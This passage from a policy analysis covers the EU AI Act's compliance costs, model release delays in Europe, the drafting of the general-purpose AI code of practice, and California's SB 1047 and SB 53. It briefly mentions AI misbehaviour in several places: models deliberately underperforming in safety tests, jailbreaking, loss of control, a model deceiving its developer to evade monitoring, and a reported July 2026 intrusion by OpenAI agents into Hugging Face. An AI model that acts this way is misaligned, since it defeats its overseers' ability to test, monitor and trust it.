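The sum is €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000, for a company that does none of this work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice and experience to reduce the cost by about 36 percent by 2025, to about 11 percent of €170,000.

Some companies would pay more than 17 percent. Certification by an outside body would add €16,800 to €23,000, bringing the total to as much as 31 percent. A new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, more than the product itself, and then €71,400 a year. The study excludes fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

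So the 17 percent figure describes a company that builds a small product for a sensitive use, such as sorting job applications, rather than a company like OpenAI. For The Future Society's 10^25 FLOP model, which costs €234 million, 17 percent would be €40 million, about 40 times the study's own estimate. Five people can write the documentation for a model of that size, and it would not take them a thousand times as many hours as documenting one that costs €234,000.

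Within months, others were repeating the figure without its context. DataGuidance's *EU* summary of the study reported 17 percent of "total AI investment costs" in its headline. In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation announced in a press release by Mueller, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that the Act would also reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry American think tank.

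The people who made the original estimate called the €31 billion "grossly exaggerated" in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They said the Center had probably multiplied 17 percent by all AI investment, although they had assumed that only 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, and that it had ignored what companies already did. ITIF (2021) stated that the analysis excluded the deterrence of investment in start-ups, so the estimate of lost investment did not measure how investors behave.

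The Center's claim about small companies was more accurate. It put the cost of a high-risk product at up to €400,000. CEPS thought this figure was the highest set-up cost for a quality management system plus a year's maintenance. CEPS agreed that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs", but only a company without such a system would pay all of them.

Axel Voss (2022), the German Christian Democrat who later defended rules for models, calculated that a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent would therefore lose 40 percent of its profit. That figure is right for the first year if the company starts from nothing. In later years, maintenance would take about 7 percent of its profit.

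Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, argued against the Center, which they called a "high-profile US lobbyist", but they also criticised the Commission's analysis.

A cost of €31 billion appeared again in March 2026 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the trade association DigitalEurope. She was writing about makers of machinery and medical devices. Even if her figure is accurate, it cannot support an exemption for developers of general-purpose models, who have different duties.

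### Models that came late or never

Safety rules that led developers to withhold models would hurt European companies even if compliance was cheap. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, looked for such cases in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

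The researchers compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. They found that 11 percent of the releases (roughly 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent (roughly 26) for Britain. The 68 cases in the dataset therefore appear to count the two markets separately.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. The biggest obstacle was data-protection law, especially the question of whether developers may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text-only models. In nine cases the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

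Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in Britain, more than any of the other companies. The most capable model at the time reached Europeans late only once, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus as a web application in Europe 71 days after the United States. European developers could use the model through the API on the same day as Americans, so a downstream company such as Tandem Health would not have been delayed.

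*GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. This is weaker support for the Act than it sounds, because the duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the period studied, and the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, after the data end. The researchers warned that enforcement might create barriers later.

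The EU had about 15 more cases than Britain, which kept nearly the same data-protection law when it left the EU but did not adopt the AI Act. GovAI points to tougher enforcement of data protection in the EU and slower guidance on what the law required. The AI Act could in principle explain the difference, but GovAI's explanation is more plausible because delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, with the Act's duties in place, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in either market.

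During that period, a few developers restricted their most sensitive models to selected customers. GovAI thinks American national-security policy may now be a greater barrier than European regulation, and cites the export controls on Anthropic's models.

The reasons given for delays are less certain than the dates. They come partly from what companies choose to announce, and a company that wants a law changed has a reason to blame it for a delay. The study also gives a minor update the same weight as a new leading model. All four companies are American, so the study doesn't show whether the rules slow European developers.

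John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, still wants governments to take delays into account when they design AI rules (Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). He is right, because when one model in nine arrives late, the people who wanted to use it lose out, even if a different law is mostly to blame.

### What data-protection law did to companies

Because the AI Act is new, the best evidence that EU digital rules can harm business comes from the GDPR. Bruegel, which is sceptical of deregulation, reviews much of this evidence and concludes that the harm is real. Several of the studies it cites found that privacy rules reduce companies' profits by limiting what they can do with data. In one case, requiring users to agree to tracking led to a 12.5 percent fall in consumers at a large online travel intermediary and lowered its advertising revenue,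 although the data of those who agreed became more valuable.

The GDPR's compulsory procedures for large or sensitive datasets cost companies about the same regardless of their sales, and Bruegel cites evidence that the web technology market became more concentrated after the law took effect. This supports the 2023 argument about fixed costs. If data-protection rules helped Google and hurt its smaller rivals, AI rules could also favour large companies over small ones.

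The compute threshold weakens the parallel with the GDPR, which applies to small businesses as well as to Google. Mistral's Large 4 is probably above the threshold, and Mistral has to spread the cost of evaluation over far fewer customers than OpenAI does. The concern therefore applies to one or two European companies, not to European start-ups in general.

Bruegel also warns against treating every cost to companies as a sign of bad regulation. Draghi complained in 2025 that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20 percent compared with American ones. Bruegel replied that a law requiring companies to collect less data makes data more expensive by design. Similarly, if a developer holds back a dangerous model and loses sales, that loss is an intended effect of the safety rules. But if it delays a model for two months because nobody can explain what a rule means,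 the public gains nothing from the delay.

The second kind of loss may hold the more important lesson for the AI Act. GovAI attributes some of the delays to the slow clarification of the GDPR, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is at least as hard to interpret as anything in the GDPR.

*The Future of European Digital Competitiveness*, from ECIPE, a think tank that favours open markets, identifies digital regulation as a key reason why Europeans use less technology and their productivity grows more slowly. But it still names underinvestment as the main reason Europe's technology sector is small.

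### Capital, energy, talent and market size

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, tried to measure how much regulation matters. They examined why the United States spends a larger share of its economy on research and development than the EU. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimated how much of the gap each of six factors could explain:

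- fragmented capital markets, 51 percent;
- the mix of industries, 48 percent;
- public research spending, 34 percent;
- the supply of venture capital, 12 percent;
- the size and integration of the market, 8 percent;
- strictness of regulation, about 2 percent.

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap. The result for regulation was not statistically different from zero, with a plausible range from minus 4 to just under 10 percent.

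This is evidence against the idea that regulation is the main reason for Europe's lag, but it has little bearing on AI safety rules. The study measured strictness with an OECD index of general product-market regulation, which was not designed to measure the burden of testing an AI model. Research spending is also only one sign of innovation.

The paper also counts patents in the fields that three major EU policies affected. For AI, it compares 2016–2020 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the Act. European AI patents grew by 98 percent and American ones by 79 percent. The authors take this as a sign that the Act did not suppress innovation, but a single year's data, from three years before the law's adoption, cannot show that. The 2021 proposal contained almost no duties for general-purpose models. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, and the authors acknowledge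 that they cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the spending.

Their results for the GDPR are mixed. European patents in privacy technology grew by 23 percent after the law took effect, compared with 47 percent in the United States. Among patents with inventors or owners in several countries, which tend to be more valuable, growth was 71 percent in Europe and 44 percent in the United States. Neither comparison measures the harm that critics describe, which falls mainly on companies that use personal data, not on those that invent ways to protect it.

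The paper is least convincing when it concludes that there is no brain drain to America. It reports that inventors in the EU did only 3 to 4 percent of the inventive work behind American companies' AI patents, while inventors in the United States did 7 to 12 percent of the work behind European companies' AI patents. But the data record where inventors live, so a French researcher who has moved to California counts as an American inventor. The figures would therefore miss the people Draghi was worried about losing.

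European AI start-ups raised $12.8 billion in 2024, according to Bruegel, while American ones raised $80.8 billion, more than six times as much. Anyone who blames the systemic-risk rules for this gap has to explain why investors also invested less in the many European start-ups that the rules do not cover.

Electricity in Europe can also cost two to three times as much as in the United States (Fortune (2026)). The Future Society estimates that the electricity to train a model at 10^25 FLOP costs €0.86 million. If an American developer pays that much, a European one paying three times the price spends an extra €1.7 million, which is more than the entire €981,000 for compliance. Both sums are small compared with the cost of chips, though developers keep paying for electricity for as long as customers use the model.

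Market size is the one structural problem that regulation can help solve. Bruegel argues that common EU rules create value when they replace differing national rules, and that uneven enforcement of the GDPR has wasted much of this benefit. It considers regulation "only one potential contributor" to Europe's problems and probably not the most important. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom both Bruegel and the LSE paper cite, calls the choice between digital regulation and innovation a false one.

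Safety rules have some economic cost. Bruegel found that none of the Commission's impact assessments for 14 major digital laws mentioned a possible loss of growth, and it criticised the Commission for now promising that deregulation will have no downside either. It prefers rules that address problems the market will not solve, so it doubts whether the Act needs to require high-risk systems to be accurate, since customers already reward accuracy. The duty to test for large-scale dangers is easier to justify by that standard, because most of the victims would not be customers.

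### Effects on companies that use AI

Most European companies will never train a large model, so the systemic-risk rules affect them only through the price, quality and availability of the models they buy. The effect on price should be tiny. If a provider passed the whole €981,000 on to 10,000 business customers, each would pay about €98 once.

The availability of models matters much more. A hospital that cannot get a useful model loses time every day, while the American provider may hardly notice the lost sales. The GovAI study is therefore better evidence about companies that use AI than about those that develop it. So far it shows that badly applied data-protection law can harm companies that use AI, but it cannot yet show whether the AI Act's rules on models could harm them too.

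People sometimes blame regulation for low AI adoption too. Draghi reports that 30 percent of large companies in the EU used AI in 2023, but only 7 percent of small and medium-sized ones. He attributes the gap to large companies having more sales over which to spread the cost of adopting AI, better data, and more skilled managers.

The rules on high-risk uses, by contrast, place costs directly on downstream companies. The 17 percent and €400,000 figures apply to these rules. Tandem sells a product that counts as a medical device, so it needs a quality management system anyway and would pay much less than the full amount. A start-up that sells software for sorting job applications might have to build one from scratch. Lawmakers could give that start-up relief without changing OpenAI's duties.

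Some evidence also supports the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's warning that lighter duties for model developers shift the burden to downstream companies. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an October 2025 policy brief, reports that companies building high-risk systems struggle to get the information they need to comply, particularly when they use open-source models, most of which are exempt from the Act's documentation duties.

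## September 2024 to August 2025: the dispute over the code of practice

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 without specifying which tests a provider of a very capable model had to run, or how much risk was too much. EU product safety laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by the European standardisation bodies. The AI Act also relies heavily on them, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But no such standards existed yet for general-purpose models, and providers' duties would apply from 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore provided for a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025, to serve until standards were ready.

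This gave the opponents of binding duties a second chance. Providers spend much less on assessing systemic risks if the code names only a few, so each draft reopened the question of how much to ask of them.

### Who wrote the code and what signing it does

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The AI Office selected them partly because they had no financial interest in the matter. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance within companies. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records 427 submissions to the opening consultation and 354 on the first draft. The chairs also held separate workshops for providers.

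The duties bind a provider whether or not it signs the code, but following it should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

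However, a provider could sign the code, do everything in it and still, in principle, break the AI Act. The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### What changed from draft to draft

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), providers had to treat six risks as systemic:

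- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation and election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

Providers also had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before release, for example by the AI Office or an outside evaluator. They had to publish their safety frameworks and reports, but could remove passages that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information. The drafters were unsure about much of this, and asked when outside testing might be counterproductive and how burdensome publication would be for companies that already published descriptions of their models.

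The second draft followed on 19 December. It no longer named disinformation, but it kept large-scale discrimination and "large-scale manipulation with risks to fundamental rights or democratic values", as Meyer (2025) reports in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. It also introduced a weaker category of additional risks for providers to consider.

The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the largest change by moving risks to democratic processes and to fundamental rights, including discrimination, to a list "for potential consideration". The drafters' summary described them as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The list also covered major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression and privacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*.

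The same draft dropped the key performance indicators, measures the AI Office could have used to check each commitment. LexisNexis (2025) describes this as a shift from prescriptive rules to results. The shift is reasonable in a field where tests go out of date within months, but it gives providers more room to decide what counts as a good result.

The third draft narrowed outside evaluation to the risks that the provider itself had identified. The final code partly reversed this change. It requires outside evaluators before release unless the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed the process, or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate if they publish what they find. The provider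 still sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators.

The final code did more to weaken public transparency. A provider publishes only summaries of its framework and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A provider could conclude that publication is unnecessary and publish nothing. The final code also weakened whistleblower protection, which was a separate commitment in the second draft but now appears only among the examples of a healthy risk culture.

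### Pressure from companies and from Washington

In 2023 the case for lighter duties had centred on Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but by early 2025 much of the pressure came from the United States. Meyer reports that the leading American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act. In February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake".

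Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, linked the third draft to American pressure. "I think there is pressure coming from the United States," he said, but he thought it naive to expect that concessions would satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had earlier insisted that the EU applied its rules equally to companies from any country. When the Commission approved the code in August, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

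Companies had leverage because signing was voluntary. If the largest developers had all refused, the AI Office would have had to judge each one's methods separately. Sixteen organisations and individual experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, wrote to Virkkunen in *Civil society's urgent warning* that they feared the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

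Their letter also quotes the drafters' explanation of the third draft, which is better evidence of motive than the timing of a speech. The drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that "many companies are already using". The organisations replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. Existing company practice clearly influenced the code. It is harder to establish whether lobbying did, because the drafters also had a legal reason for the change.

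Tech Policy Press reports that one participant in an off-the-record discussion also made the competitiveness argument, speaking of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. But the shorter list would not obviously help small developers. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, objected in its comments, *EU AI Act*, that the risks still on the compulsory list would exclude smaller companies and researchers. It wanted developers to focus on more immediate concerns. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes rare specialists and tight security, whereas many university departments could test it for discrimination. A code that concentrates on extreme risks may therefore suit OpenAI better than a start-up.

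### The negotiators' letter of March 2025

On 25 March 2025, eight of the people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen, and Meyer published their letter in full. Benifei signed first, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Spanish presidency, second. The other six had been shadow rapporteurs:

- Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune, of the centre-right European People's Party;
- Petar Vitanov, a social democrat;
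- Svenja Hahn, a liberal;
- Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, of the Greens.

Some of them did not usually favor heavy regulation. In 2023 Voss had opposed classing chatbots as high-risk, and Hahn had praised Parliament's compromise as innovation-friendly.

They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". They were in a good position to know what was intended, but trilogues leave no detailed minutes, and a court would look first at the text of the law.

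The signatories also began with the text, pointing out that the legal definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and that the examples in Recital 110 include discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital-rights organisation CDT, had made the same point a week earlier.

The signatories then argued that the drafters had confused whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category with which risks its provider must assess once it is there. Classification depends on the model's capabilities, usually inferred from training compute, or on its reach. In the signatories' view, the provider of a classified model must assess every kind of systemic risk in the definition, without any further test of severity. They compared this to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms,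 under which a platform has to assess a set of risks once the Commission has designated it as very large.

Their last argument was that if the AI Act requires providers to assess risks to fundamental rights, a code of practice cannot remove that duty. They cited a line of judgments in which the EU's Court of Justice held that only the legislature may set the essential rules on a subject.

### Does the definition support them?

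The signatories left out the part of the definition that most helps the drafters. Article 3(65) first requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and only then mentions fundamental rights, as one of the areas in which the effects may be felt. The letter also quotes the definition as "significant due to their reach", although the Act refers to a significant impact on the EU market. Someone who read only the letter would conclude that any risk to fundamental rights counts as systemic once a model is in the category.

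In a July 2025 statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. This reading fits the definition's wording. For example, a model might rank job applicants with foreign names lower than others. Much simpler software can do the same, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and the Act's rules on high-risk uses already cover recruitment. The comparison with the Digital Services Act is weak because that law names fundamental rights and elections among the risks to assess and has no such condition about capabilities.

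But the wording does not justify the third draft. A model that can hold a million separate conversations with voters, each adapted to the person's fears, threatens elections in a way that older software could not. Advanced capabilities can also make discrimination worse, such as when a model acts on its own in thousands of companies and nobody can follow its reasoning. Whether such a risk is specific to a model's advanced capabilities depends on the model, so the provider has to investigate to find out, which the third draft did not require.

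A very strict reading of "specific" would also have the odd effect of leaving some providers with extra duties but no systemic risks to assess, because the Commission can designate a model for its reach even if it has no high-impact capabilities. The optional list also included major accidents and critical infrastructure, which are hard to dismiss as matters of ordinary bias.

Supporters of the third draft also argued that risks to fundamental rights arise mainly in the finished product, so downstream companies should deal with them. The civil society groups answered that the way a provider trains and adjusts a model affects these risks too. Both points are true of Tandem Health's medical scribe. Tandem can check whether the scribe makes more errors with patients who have an accent, but only the model's provider can retrain the model.

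The argument from case law depends on the argument about the definition, because a code that omits a duty the Act never contained does not encroach on the legislature's powers. A code of practice also has less force than an implementing law. It binds nobody and leaves Article 55 unchanged, so a provider that skipped an "optional" risk might still have broken the Act. The signatories warned about this legal uncertainty, which would have been bad for companies as well. But the Commission could hardly have fined a provider for relying on a code it had approved, so the change would in practice have narrowed the law.

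The signatories were therefore wrong to treat every risk to fundamental rights as systemic, but they were right that providers should not be free to ignore these risks altogether. The final code comes close to this position.

### Which risks the final code makes mandatory

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its appendix prints the full definition, including the words that the letter left out. Every provider that signs the chapter must assess four risks:

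- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack, or makes an attack or accident more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

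The first draft listed the automation of AI research separately, but it now falls under loss of control. Threats to elections are again partly covered, under manipulation.

For other risks, the provider must first list those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society that could be systemic, drawing on examples such as discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It then examines their nature and sources, decides which are systemic, and must assess those in full too. So a provider must now consider discrimination, but it can still decide that the risk is not systemic.

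### From framework to model report

For example, a provider training a model that is good at writing software, and so could pose a risk of cyber offence, first writes a Safety and Security Framework setting out how it will judge and control risks. It must approve the framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

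The framework divides each of the four mandatory risks into tiers that the provider can measure. The code leaves the content to the provider, which might choose these for cyber offence:

1. The model helps a trained attacker work faster.
2. It can take over a small, poorly defended network without human help.
3. It can take over a large, well-defended network without human help.

At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier would require and gives an estimate of when the provider will have a model that reaches the next tier.

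The provider then develops scenarios, such as criminals using the model to shut down a hospital group's computers. It gathers information on past attacks and tests the model. Testers must get as much out of the model as a real attacker could and guard against the model deliberately doing badly in tests. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the evaluations cannot start until training ends, they add a delay of about a month. The Future Society's estimate left out the cost of such delays. From the results, the provider estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm, either in figures or in words such as "unlikely" and "high".

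Suppose the tests put the model in tier 2. The provider compares this result with its framework and adds a safety margin, because the testers may have missed something and later updates may make the model more capable. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must not release the model as it stands. It could train the model to refuse requests for help with hacking, or offer it only to vetted customers, and must then repeat the assessment. The safeguards must withstand jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

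The provider must also protect the model's parameters from theft, including theft by a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

By the time it releases a model, the provider sends the AI Office a Model Report. In it, the provider explains why it judged the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgment. The provider also describes every relevant test and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days after release, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

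Monitoring continues after release, and for its most capable models the provider generally has to update the report at least every six months. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters;
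- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

In the hospital scenario, the provider would probably have two days from learning that its model was involved.

These rules are far stricter than the model card that France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023. Their main weakness is that the provider decides how much risk is acceptable. A careless company could set its risk tiers so high that no model ever reaches them. The AI Office can challenge such a framework, but only if its staff understand cyberattacks or biology well enough to see the problem.

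The code also makes concessions to smaller and less advanced developers. Small and medium-sized companies may write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. A provider does not have to protect a model's parameters if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, and the duty to protect them ends when the provider publishes them. That would greatly limit security costs for Mistral, which released the parameters of Large 4 about three weeks after the preview. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, Mistral would still have to test it for the four risks.

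### A split verdict in July 2025

Benifei and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, co-chaired Parliament's working group on AI. They welcomed the code as a compromise that offered a necessary "first layer of protection", but worried about how the Commission would apply it (Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*). Benifei credited the Act's negotiators with securing important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. "Model providers obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code," he said.

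Both men also joined Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak in a protest, as Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The five accused the Commission of allowing public transparency provisions to be removed, and rules on assessing and reducing risk to be weakened, at the last minute. They asked why it had not consulted Parliament about such significant changes "while most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". If so, those companies saw the final draft before the legislators did. The complaint about transparency fits the final text, which requires much less publication than the first draft did.

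It was consistent to both welcome the code and protest, because the alternative to an imperfect code was probably no code, with three weeks left before the duties began to apply.

Industry groups had the opposite complaint. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, called the code too prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. He complained more about copyright than about the safety measures, which he acknowledged the drafters had streamlined. Some companies wanted parts of the Act delayed by two years, but the Commission refused at the time.

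The drafters had written the safety chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, or to give providers a quick way to show that a model was not among the most advanced. This was better advice for protecting small developers than shortening the list of risks, because a company outside the rules avoids the whole cost of compliance. The drafters also wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and much higher pay for technical experts.

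### Who signed

On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 companies that had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies the French and German governments had tried to protect in 2023.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). This is almost the reverse of the three governments' position in 2023, when they accepted compulsory documentation and opposed binding safety duties.

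Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first objection has some merit, because following the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. But refusing to sign does not make the law clearer for Meta, which still has the same duties under Article 55 for any model with systemic risk.

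The Commission's list later grew to 28 full signatories. By September 2026 it had shrunk to 21, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Eight little-known signatories had dropped off, including Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission gives no reason on its page, but some of the eight may not have developed general-purpose models and so had no need to sign. No major developer had left, and Meta and the best-known Chinese developers were still absent.

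OpenAI's signature means much more than most of the others. The European Commission lets a company with no systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter voluntarily, and doing so brings it few unavoidable costs. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that European companies can easily bear the systemic-risk rules. It is better evidence about the American developers to which those rules mainly apply, since nearly all of them agreed to the procedure despite their government's objections.

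The signatories now have a joint taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. They appear to need this help. In October 2026, two months after the AI Office began sending providers formal requests for information, the Commission published a study of a single commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which contains a detailed checklist for deciding who within a company is responsible for systemic risk.

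## 2024 to 2026: the same dispute in the United States and Britain

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so state legislatures considered imposing binding duties. California mattered most, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all based there.

### California's SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold, at a cost above $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute figure every year.

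Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

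The release ban and the audits went beyond the AI Act, which has neither. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30 percent. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would be $20 million and $60 million.

Wiener had already softened the bill. An early version, quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, allowed a "positive safety determination" only if a developer could reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, which nobody knows how to do for a large model. The final bill asked for "reasonable care", the usual standard in American accident law. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Wiener also dropped a planned regulatory agency and the threat of perjury charges that August, and limited fines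 to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, attributes the changes to "productive conversations". In July, Anthropic (2024) had made amendments a condition of its support.

Wiener argued that California did not have to choose between innovation and safety, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The bill proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. A start-up whose models cost less than $100 million to train would have had no safety duties under the bill, and might have gained access to the cluster if the state had later funded it.

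Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, partly because it would have set a national standard in practice (Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) opens with the industry's importance to California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that a threshold based on cost and compute would give the public a "false sense of security", since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

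Newsom's second objection is the one France, Germany and Italy had made in 2023, and it fails in the same way for dangers that come from a model's capabilities. His first objection is stronger now, because SB 1047 would probably not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models. But that is a reason to cover more models, and his other objection was that the bill covered too much. He did agree with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

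### What SB 53 kept

Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on them. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom therefore accepted the measure of risk he had rejected a year earlier, in a form that is harder to update because a state department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature. The law's lighter duties explain his change of mind better than the reasons in his veto message do.

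The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) provides unusually direct evidence of what industry pressure achieved. It lists the changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. They also made developers' risk assessments of models in internal use confidential. The bill also omits SB 1047's release ban and shutdown requirement.

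The surviving requirements are mostly about transparency. A large developer must write and publish its own framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it doesn't follow that framework. This resembles the "mandatory self-regulation" that the three European governments wanted, except that California did not postpone the penalties. SB 53's publication requirements are stricter than those in the EU's code of practice.

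The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but late amendments narrowed the term. Developers have to report the theft of a model's parameters only if it results in death or injury. Only one of the four kinds of incident requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, with no reported injuries, the law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way.

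Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed it.

### New York's RAISE Act

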